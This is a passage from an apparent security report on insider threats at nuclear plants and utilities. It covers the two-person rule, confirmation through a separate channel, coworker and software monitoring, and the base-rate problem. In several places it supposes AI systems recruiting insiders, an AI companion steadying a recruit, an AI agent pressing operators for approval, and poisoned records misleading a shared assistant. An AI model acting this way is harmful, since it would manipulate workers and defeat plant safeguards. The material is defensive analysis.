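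A recruited insider may find it easier to deceive the second person than to recruit them. For example, a supervisor could tell a junior colleague that management had ordered a change. Schouten cites a survey at a large energy organization that found seniority affected whether employees would intervene when a colleague behaved suspiciously. The Air Force's conditions reduce this problem by requiring both people to understand the task and to stop a wrong act. A trainee who signs whatever the supervisor signs meets neither condition in practice.

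### One message that misleads both people

Deception is a harder test of the rule because an attacker can deliberately create a common cause of failure by sending both people the same story. A flood or a manufacturing defect may make backup pumps fail together by accident, but an attacker can study the plant beforehand.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 shows how one misleading display can affect a whole crew. A control room light showed that a valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The valve remained open for more than two hours while the reactor lost cooling water. Several trained people were in the room, but they were relying on the same light. That display misled them by accident, whereas the Stuxnet software, discovered in 2010, was designed to mislead operators. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment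 plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

Suppose a false instruction would fool one operator 20 percent of the time. If a second operator judged it using completely separate information, it would fool both only 4 percent of the time. But if both read the same message on the same screen, and 80 percent of failures therefore had a common cause, it would fool both 16 percent of the time, and the plant would gain very little from paying for a second person.

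The two-person rule is weaker when both people consult the same AI assistant. If two operators separately ask it whether a change is safe, their answers come from the same model and probably the same documents. A false document in the plant's records could mislead both operators, as could an ordinary mistake by the model. Using assistants from two different companies would not help much if both assistants searched those records. An assistant could be a useful check if it had information an attacker could not alter, such as readings from a separate set of sensors.

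### Confirmation through a separate channel

To restore independence, at least one person has to get information from a source the attacker does not control. The operator can call the supposed sender on a number the plant already has, or ask a colleague in the field to read a gauge on the equipment. The Air Force uses a similar method during some maintenance at its missile sites. The team closes a door with a numbered seal and confirms the number with someone off site when applying the seal and again when breaking it. Anyone who secretly replaced the seal would also have to deceive or recruit the person holding the number.

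In the earlier example, the false instruction fooled both operators 16 percent of the time. If they confirmed instructions through a separate channel 90 percent of the time, and those checks exposed 95 percent of fakes, the attacker's chance of success would fall to 2.3 percent. If they confirmed only half the time, it would be 8.5 percent. Confirmation therefore needs to be routine, so that it does not depend on an operator becoming suspicious first.

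The channel used to confirm a request also has to be separate from the one that delivered it. Replying to a suspicious email, or calling the phone number in it, leads back to the attacker. An incoming call from a familiar voice is not good confirmation either, because AI can imitate voices. Even when the operator calls a known number, the person who answers must know whether the request is real. A manager who has received the same false email could confirm it in good faith.

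Evidence from the equipment is often better than another opinion. The maintainer who refused the AI agent's code in July 2026 did so after a student ran it on an isolated system. At a plant, a technician might check the pump named in an urgent repair order and find it running normally.

Someone other than the employee who received the request should call to confirm it. If one employee did both, a recruited insider could pretend to have made the call. If a second person calls, the insider would have to recruit that person or arrange a false answer on the other end. Separating the two roles makes the procedure useful against recruitment as well as deception.

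### Sagan's argument against extra safeguards

Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites, as US officials had rushed to do after the September 11 attacks, could make the sites less secure. A single failure could defeat several guards at once, particularly if one of the new guards was an insider. Guards might also do less because they expected others to do the work ("social shirking"), and an organization that felt safer might take more risks ("overcompensation").

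An Air Force mistake in August 2007 resembles social shirking. A bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, believing that the missiles carried no warheads. Several teams had skipped or cut short checks that would have revealed the warheads, and the Air Force did not notice for about 36 hours. Each team may have assumed that another had checked the missiles properly.

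*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's reasons in a computer simulation of a simple security system. When common failures were included, adding guards could make the system less secure. Shirking made the system less efficient and worsened the effect of common failures, but overcompensation did not cause added guards to reduce security. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it doesn't measure how often these problems occur at real sites. The design researcher Donald Norman endorsed the argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) and wrote that many attempts to improve security weaken it.

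In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Matthew Bunn partly disagreed with Sagan. He argued that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit, and that Sagan's argument proves only that managers should think carefully about the number. But he also added possible harms to the list, including that guards might stop feeling like valued members of a team. Interviews with guards gave some evidence that this had happened at US nuclear plants after 2001.

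The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how much shirking would outweigh the benefit of the two-person rule, which was Sagan's concern. If an operator working alone misses 1 percent of ordinary errors and a tenth of failures have a common cause, a pair would do worse than the lone operator only if having a partner made each person miss more than six times as many errors. Some shirking is likely, but that much seems unlikely in most crews.

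The result is very different for the false message that fools one operator 20 percent of the time. If 80 percent of failures have a common cause, the pair does worse than one operator working alone once each member's chance of being fooled rises to about 25 percent. An operator who expects a partner to check the message could easily become that much less careful. Sagan's argument is therefore much stronger against two people reading the same message than against two people with separate information.

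The rule can also backfire by giving more people access. If a plant has to qualify 100 people instead of 50 so that they can work in pairs, the chance that at least one is willing to help a saboteur rises from 4.9 to 9.5 percent in the earlier example. The rule would then have to stop about half of the willing insiders to offset that increase. A plant that enforces it strictly should do much better than that. But where people often leave their partners alone, as Leonid Smirnov's colleagues did when he stole uranium, an insider can wait for one of those moments to act.

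### Small crews and emergencies

Keeping one extra person on duty at all times takes at least four employees, because a week has 168 hours, and probably five after allowing for leave and training. If each cost $150,000 a year, five would cost $750,000. A nuclear plant could afford that for its most sensitive work, but a waterworks with four operators would have to more than double its operating staff.

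Small utilities can reserve the rule for the few actions that could cause serious harm, such as switching off an automatic protection system. The second person could be an engineer on call or an operator at a neighboring utility, taking part by phone or video. A remote partner sees less of the equipment and may depend on what the first person chooses to show. But they are less likely to have received the same false message, and they can contact its supposed sender independently. Where a remote partner isn't possible, a mandatory delay before a risky change would give a lone operator time to confirm it.

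In an emergency, waiting for a second person could be dangerous, whatever the size of the crew. The Air Force allows people to depart from the rule when there is an immediate threat to their safety or to the security of a weapon, and requires a report afterwards. An attacker who wanted to get around the rule would naturally claim an emergency. A plant can limit this danger by letting any operator act alone to make the plant safer, for example by shutting it down, while always requiring two people to disable safety systems. A false alarm could still cause an unnecessary shutdown, but that would usually be far less harmful than running the plant without those systems.

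## Monitoring: coworkers, supervisors and a software trial at a Texas reactor

The two-person rule covers only a few sensitive acts, so plants rely on monitoring for most of the working day. Coworkers and supervisors look out for worrying changes in a colleague, and software can learn when people normally open doors or log in to computers and flag anything unusual. Monitoring gives a plant some chance of catching a recruited insider but much less chance of noticing a deceived one.

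### What coworkers notice

Everyone with unescorted access to a US nuclear plant must report questionable behavior by others with the same access. Under the access rule in the eCFR, each report goes to the reviewing official, who must reassess the reported person's access. If the official has reason to doubt that person's trustworthiness, the person loses access during the investigation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Behavioral observation* (2008) adds a duty to watch for drug use, drinking on duty and fatigue. Another section of the fitness-for-duty rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Behavioral observation*, extends reporting to behavior away from work and to a colleague's character or reputation.

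Drug testing provides a rare measure of how accurately suspicion identifies drug and alcohol use. Nuclear Regulatory Commission figures for 1996 and 1997 separate random tests from for-cause tests, which plants order when something about a worker raises concern. About 0.3 percent of random tests were positive, compared with 16 percent of for-cause tests in 1996 and 21 percent in 1997, so workers under suspicion were 50 to 70 times as likely to test positive as workers picked at random. But about four out of five suspected workers tested negative, and random testing found more drug and alcohol use overall, with 374 positive tests over the two years against 287 from for-cause testing.

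Recruitment is probably harder to notice than drug use, since agreeing to sell a document doesn't cause symptoms such as slurred speech. Even if coworkers noticed both equally well, and one employee in 1,000 was a recruited insider, only about 7 percent of the people they reported would be recruited insiders.

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2014 *Best Practices for Behavioral Observation Programs at Operating Power Reactors*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory listed 18 ways to improve these programs. It advised observing people repeatedly, because a glance during the morning safety briefing is not enough to judge whether someone is fit for work. It also advised protecting employees who report a colleague and measuring whether the program works.

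The Commission's 2026 proposals would drop many annual supervisor reviews and require fitness-for-duty refresher training every 24 months instead of every 12, according to Pillsbury. Microreactors could use live video and audio for some observation, because they may have few supervisors on site. Remote observation is better than none, but a supervisor watching by video cannot smell alcohol on a worker.

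### The trial in Texas

Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether an artificial neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, could do part of this work by learning a nuclear facility's routines and detecting departures from them (Williams, Abbott and Charlton, 2020, *Phase I Closeout Report*). They connected a commercial product called ReconaSense to the door and alarm systems of the university's teaching laboratory, which has a small research reactor. The laboratory was a fairly hard place to start because students, faculty and visitors come and go at irregular times.

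Over 90 days the system collected 13,653 door-access records and 694 intrusion-sensor records. The researchers excluded the quiet weeks around the winter holiday from their analysis of door use and found clear routines in the remaining data. Administrative and operations staff arrived within narrow periods each day. Undergraduates as a group arrived at widely varying times, but the four whose records the researchers examined separately each arrived at much more regular times. Software that compares people with their own habits could therefore detect changes that a comparison with the whole group would miss.

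The researchers then staged several insider scenarios. The system detected and refused every plain attempt to enter a restricted area without permission. Results were mixed when someone used a colleague's credentials. The system had difficulty recognizing someone scouting the fuel storage area, partly because a motion sensor does not identify who is moving.

An ordinary badge reader also refuses people who lack permission, so the system's perfect score on that test adds little. The system did poorly at detecting scouting by someone allowed in the room, which is closer to what a real insider might do. The researchers described the work as a proof of concept and said testing had been limited. They did not report how many attempts they staged or how many false alarms the system raised during normal work.

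In a follow-up paper, *A New Approach to Insider Threat Detection & Mitigation for Critical Infrastructure* (2023), Williams, Abbott and colleagues added three more data sets and a second product, for a total of about 135,000 door records. The first product improved on some of the harder tests as it collected more data. The second failed some tests that the first had mostly passed, and both still detected scouting poorly. They argue that software that keeps learning should raise fewer false alarms as routines change, but they again give no false-alarm rate.

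The same paper describes an imaginary student, Jane, whose professor invites her to watch an experiment in a part of the building where she has never worked. Nobody tells the security staff, so the system raises her risk rating although she has done nothing wrong. A plant needs to know how many innocent people the software would flag for each real insider.

### Why most flags fall on innocent people

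In a hypothetical plant with 1,000 staff, one person is a recruited insider. The plant's software catches 90 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On average it flags 0.9 insiders and about 10 innocent people, so the chance that a given flag is correct is 0.9 ÷ 10.9, or about 8 percent. When insiders are very rare, even a small error rate among innocent staff produces more false flags than correct ones, which is known as the base-rate problem.

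The real share of correct flags would probably be much lower, because few plants are likely to have a recruited insider at any given time. If one plant in 100 has a recruited insider, only about one flag in 1,100 across all the plants is correct.

The software also makes new errors each time it assesses the staff. If it assesses them monthly and its errors are independent, about 11 percent of innocent employees get at least one flag in a year. If it assesses them every working day, 92 percent do. In practice the errors would not be independent, and people who often swap shifts would probably get many of the flags.

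If each investigation takes ten hours, monthly assessments would lead to about 1,200 hours a year of investigating innocent people, more than half of one full-time job. A large utility could spare those hours, but the damage to trust may be harder to repair. Colleagues will notice if an operator suddenly cannot come to work. They may then hesitate to report a friend's odd behavior or their own mistake, even though a few early reports can expose a whole recruitment campaign.

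Investigators also lose trust in the software and may only glance at the eleventh flag if the first ten led nowhere. A plant can also set the software to ignore whatever keeps causing false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of collections of detection rules, reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist. Each may be sensible when added, but a plant that never reviews them could gradually stop looking for the behavior it bought the software to find.

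A second check helps if it uses different information. If it also flags 90 percent of the insiders and 10 percent of the innocent people flagged in the example, the share of flagged people who are insiders rises from 8 to 45 percent, though the two checks together miss 19 percent of insiders. The gain is smaller if both checks make the same mistakes. For example, an employee covering a sick colleague's shift may look unusual in both the door records and the computer records.

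*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical model of catching insiders with decoys, finds that the threshold of evidence that minimizes harm depends on how harmful it is to miss an insider compared with falsely accusing someone. A plant could reasonably use different thresholds for different responses. A weak signal might justify checking a work schedule, which does almost no harm if the employee is innocent, but suspending an operator should require much more evidence.

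### Better software, in simulations

Newer research reports false alarms more openly, but it mostly covers office networks and cloud computing. Much of it uses simulated data because companies rarely publish records of their insiders. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a technology company with 200 people and 26 types of attack, including misuse of access by insiders. Its systems produced about 415,000 log entries a day.

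| Detection method | Attacks found | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what is normal for each person, device and service | 56% | 317 |
| Rules that check events against work schedules and equipment lists, with exceptions for known harmless activity | 60% | 62 |
| Combining weak signals and giving rare ones more weight | 63% | 11 |
| Combining signals across linked people, devices and services | 71% | 19 |

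The first method is the closest to the Texas trial. At ten minutes per alarm, its false alarms would take about 53 hours of work every day. Combining signals worked far better, so a utility should not judge this kind of software by its simplest form.

Language models can also review alarms before a person sees them. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that AI agents could help because telling an insider from an honest employee with an unusual task requires knowing the person's role and current work. In Canale's simulation, a language model dismissed 90 percent of the false alarms it reviewed, but also 31 to 44 percent of the real attacks. A complete system that limited which alarms the model could dismiss found 61 percent of attacks, with about six false alarms a day. It found 17 percent of attacks of the types that Canale had held back while tuning the system. Sabotage through an AI recruiter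 would be new to almost any detection system, so the 17 percent figure may be the better guide.

The simulation also made detection easier by providing complete records from every system. When Canale ran the methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the methods found the staged attacks only once within a limit of ten false alarms a day. Plants often have older equipment that keeps few records, so their results could be closer to those from Los Alamos.

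Other studies show a similar trade-off. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) cut false alarms on a widely used insider data set from about 80 a day to 6 by requiring supporting evidence. Another method it tested raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but found almost no insiders. The data set is synthetic, and 1.26 percent of its daily user records are malicious, probably a far higher share than at any plant. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), two language models found all four malicious records among 385, but one wrongly flagged just over 10 percent of the normal records, or about ten false alarms for each malicious record.

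The choice of model can matter a great deal. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested how well ten language models could find insiders in a simulated company. Two models had identical scores for their final verdicts, but in an earlier period when nobody was doing anything wrong, one flagged 1 of 48 employees and the other flagged 39. Newer models may do better, but a utility should still ask a vendor for both the verdict score and the false-alarm rate, measured on ordinary days at a plant like its own.

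### Recruited on a personal phone

A utility can log the use of its own computers and doors, but an AI recruiter would probably talk to an employee at home through a personal phone. The utility has no right to read those messages. It can see only the effects at work, and some kinds of help an employee could give the recruiter would have few effects there.

Monitoring can detect an employee who starts collecting documents unrelated to the job or visiting rooms at unusual times. Luke Walker, who manages threat intelligence at the uranium enrichment company Urenco, lists odd login times, large downloads and changes to system settings among the things to monitor (Walker 2024, *A Nuclear Operator Approach to Identify Credible Cyber Insider Threats*). Walker also gives the example of a bank employee who offered access to the bank's systems on a criminal forum. The employee had money problems, felt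 underappreciated, logged in at strange times and became withdrawn. Each of these signs is common among innocent people, but together they would justify a conversation with the employee.

An engineer who sells a maintenance schedule they open every week may leave no unusual record. The engineer may show no stress either, since an AI companion might steady a recruit as Rodney Wilkinson's girlfriend steadied him at Koeberg. Monitoring is therefore more likely to catch a recruit who must do something new, such as enter an unfamiliar area, than one whose ordinary work already provides what the recruiter wants.

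### When the employee has done nothing unusual

Deception is even harder to detect. A deceived operator uses their own login during their own shift, and may follow the procedure exactly because the false instruction looks like a normal one. Software trained on that operator's habits would detect nothing unusual.

Monitoring is more likely to work if the deception leads to a stolen login, because the intruder may behave differently from the account's owner. At Wolf Creek, the hackers used one employee's account dozens of times in a week, which good monitoring might have detected. But the software may then flag the victim as a threat. In one of Flynt's scenarios, an attacker phones an employee called Chris, and shortly afterwards someone logs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models linked the call to the login, but eight classified Chris as suspicious or a likely threat.

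The other two models cleared Chris because his normal work continued on his usual devices while the intruder was logged in. An investigator at a utility could look for the same evidence before treating the account's owner as a suspect. This is only one scenario with one victim, but it is another reason to treat honest mistakes separately from misconduct.

### Checking the act, the tools and the message

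A plant can avoid some of these problems by checking whether an act makes sense under current conditions, whoever performs it. For example, software could flag a request to switch off an alarm for maintenance when no maintenance is scheduled. The check works the same way for recruited and deceived employees because it does not depend on their motives.

False alarms also do less harm here. If operators make 50 important changes a month and the software wrongly flags 2 percent of them, someone has to confirm one legitimate change a month, and nobody is accused. The software has to check changes against information that the attacker has not also falsified. A fake work order could add fake maintenance to the schedule, so readings from separate sensors are more reliable than another entry in the same database. Unusual plant conditions would cause more false alarms, and operators would need a quick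 way to override the software when they are making the plant safer.

Utilities should also log how staff use AI tools at work. The logs could show that an assistant gave an operator false information, or that someone pasted a password into a chat. *ADR* (2026) describes a company that monitors such tools and sends suspicious sessions to human reviewers. The reviewers judged 34 percent of the alerts to be real problems, most often exposed passwords or other credentials. Another 17 percent were real but harmless, mainly the work of the company's own security testers, and 49 percent were false. These alerts were right far more often than those in the example of the 1,000 employees, probably because careless handling of passwords is much more common than betrayal.

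A utility that uses AI agents should also log every request the agents make to employees, so that a supervisor can see when an agent is pressing an operator for approval. Neither kind of log would reveal a chatbot on an employee's own phone, so the utility depends on the employee to report it.

Oak Ridge's advice to protect people who report colleagues should therefore also cover people who report a strange job offer or their own mistake. A utility could promise in writing not to punish employees who report promptly, and let them report to someone other than their supervisor. Walker recommends a reporting portal and a supportive culture, and employees are unlikely to use the portal without that culture.

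Many programs have no good way to tell whether these measures work. In a survey in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs*, published by INSA, a US intelligence and national security association, one respondent hoped that training was encouraging people to report "but we've had no reports". That could mean nothing had happened or nobody had spoken up. A utility could test whether staff report by occasionally sending them harmless approaches, such as a fake consulting offer, and measuring how many people report them and how quickly. It should tell staff in advance that it runs such tests, and use the results to improve the program rather than to discipline anyone.

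### Privacy, unions and bias

The people being monitored have good reasons to object. The Texas researchers anonymized their data and grouped people by type of job, but noted that a working system would also use individual identities. A utility would then have a detailed record of each person's movements. The charts from the trial mostly show when people arrive at work, and a manager could use them to punish lateness. Pillsbury expects that unions may resist walk-through drug screening at microreactors, and they would have at least as much reason to resist constant tracking.

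Employees in sensitive jobs accept less privacy than most people, and a plant already has to know who has entered its vital areas. That supports monitoring those areas and the computers that control equipment, but not tracking everyone everywhere. A utility could ban using security data to judge performance, delete the data after a fixed period, and let a union representative check that it follows both rules. Staff at US nuclear plants already have the right to review and correct information from their background investigations. Extending that right to flags raised by monitoring software would be reasonable, though the utility might have to delay disclosure during an active investigation.

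Bias is a separate problem. People and software can both mistake harmless differences between people for signs of a threat. *HBEE* (2026), which simulated an office using AI characters, warns that apparent signs of an insider may reflect illness, family trouble, a change of role or neurodivergence. It adds that a system that follows coworkers' suspicions could single out innocent people if a real insider adapts to it. It recommends using flags only to decide what a human should investigate, never to punish someone automatically.

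In *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Nuclear Security Culture*, Sneha Nair of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, argues that American nuclear security has focused too much on foreign and jihadist threats and so misses domestic extremists. Her main example is Brandon Russell, who founded a neo-Nazi group and then served in the Florida National Guard. He shared extremist views at work and wrote online about attacking a nuclear plant near Miami. Police arrested him in 2017 with explosives and radioactive material.

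Sharif Mobley's coworkers apparently never reported his talk of holy war, which suggests that Nair is wrong to think colleagues would almost certainly have reported someone with jihadist views. Employees' silence about colleagues may be a more general problem than she allows. She is still right that a program that defines the threat too narrowly will miss people. Unfair suspicion could also make employees from some groups less willing to report an approach.

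Training should therefore describe specific conduct, such as threatening violence or asking for information the job does not require, and leave out nationality and religion. A utility should also check whether some groups are flagged more than others and how often those flags prove correct. Real insiders are so rare that a utility may need years to learn much about accuracy, but a large difference between groups in the number of false alarms would show up sooner.
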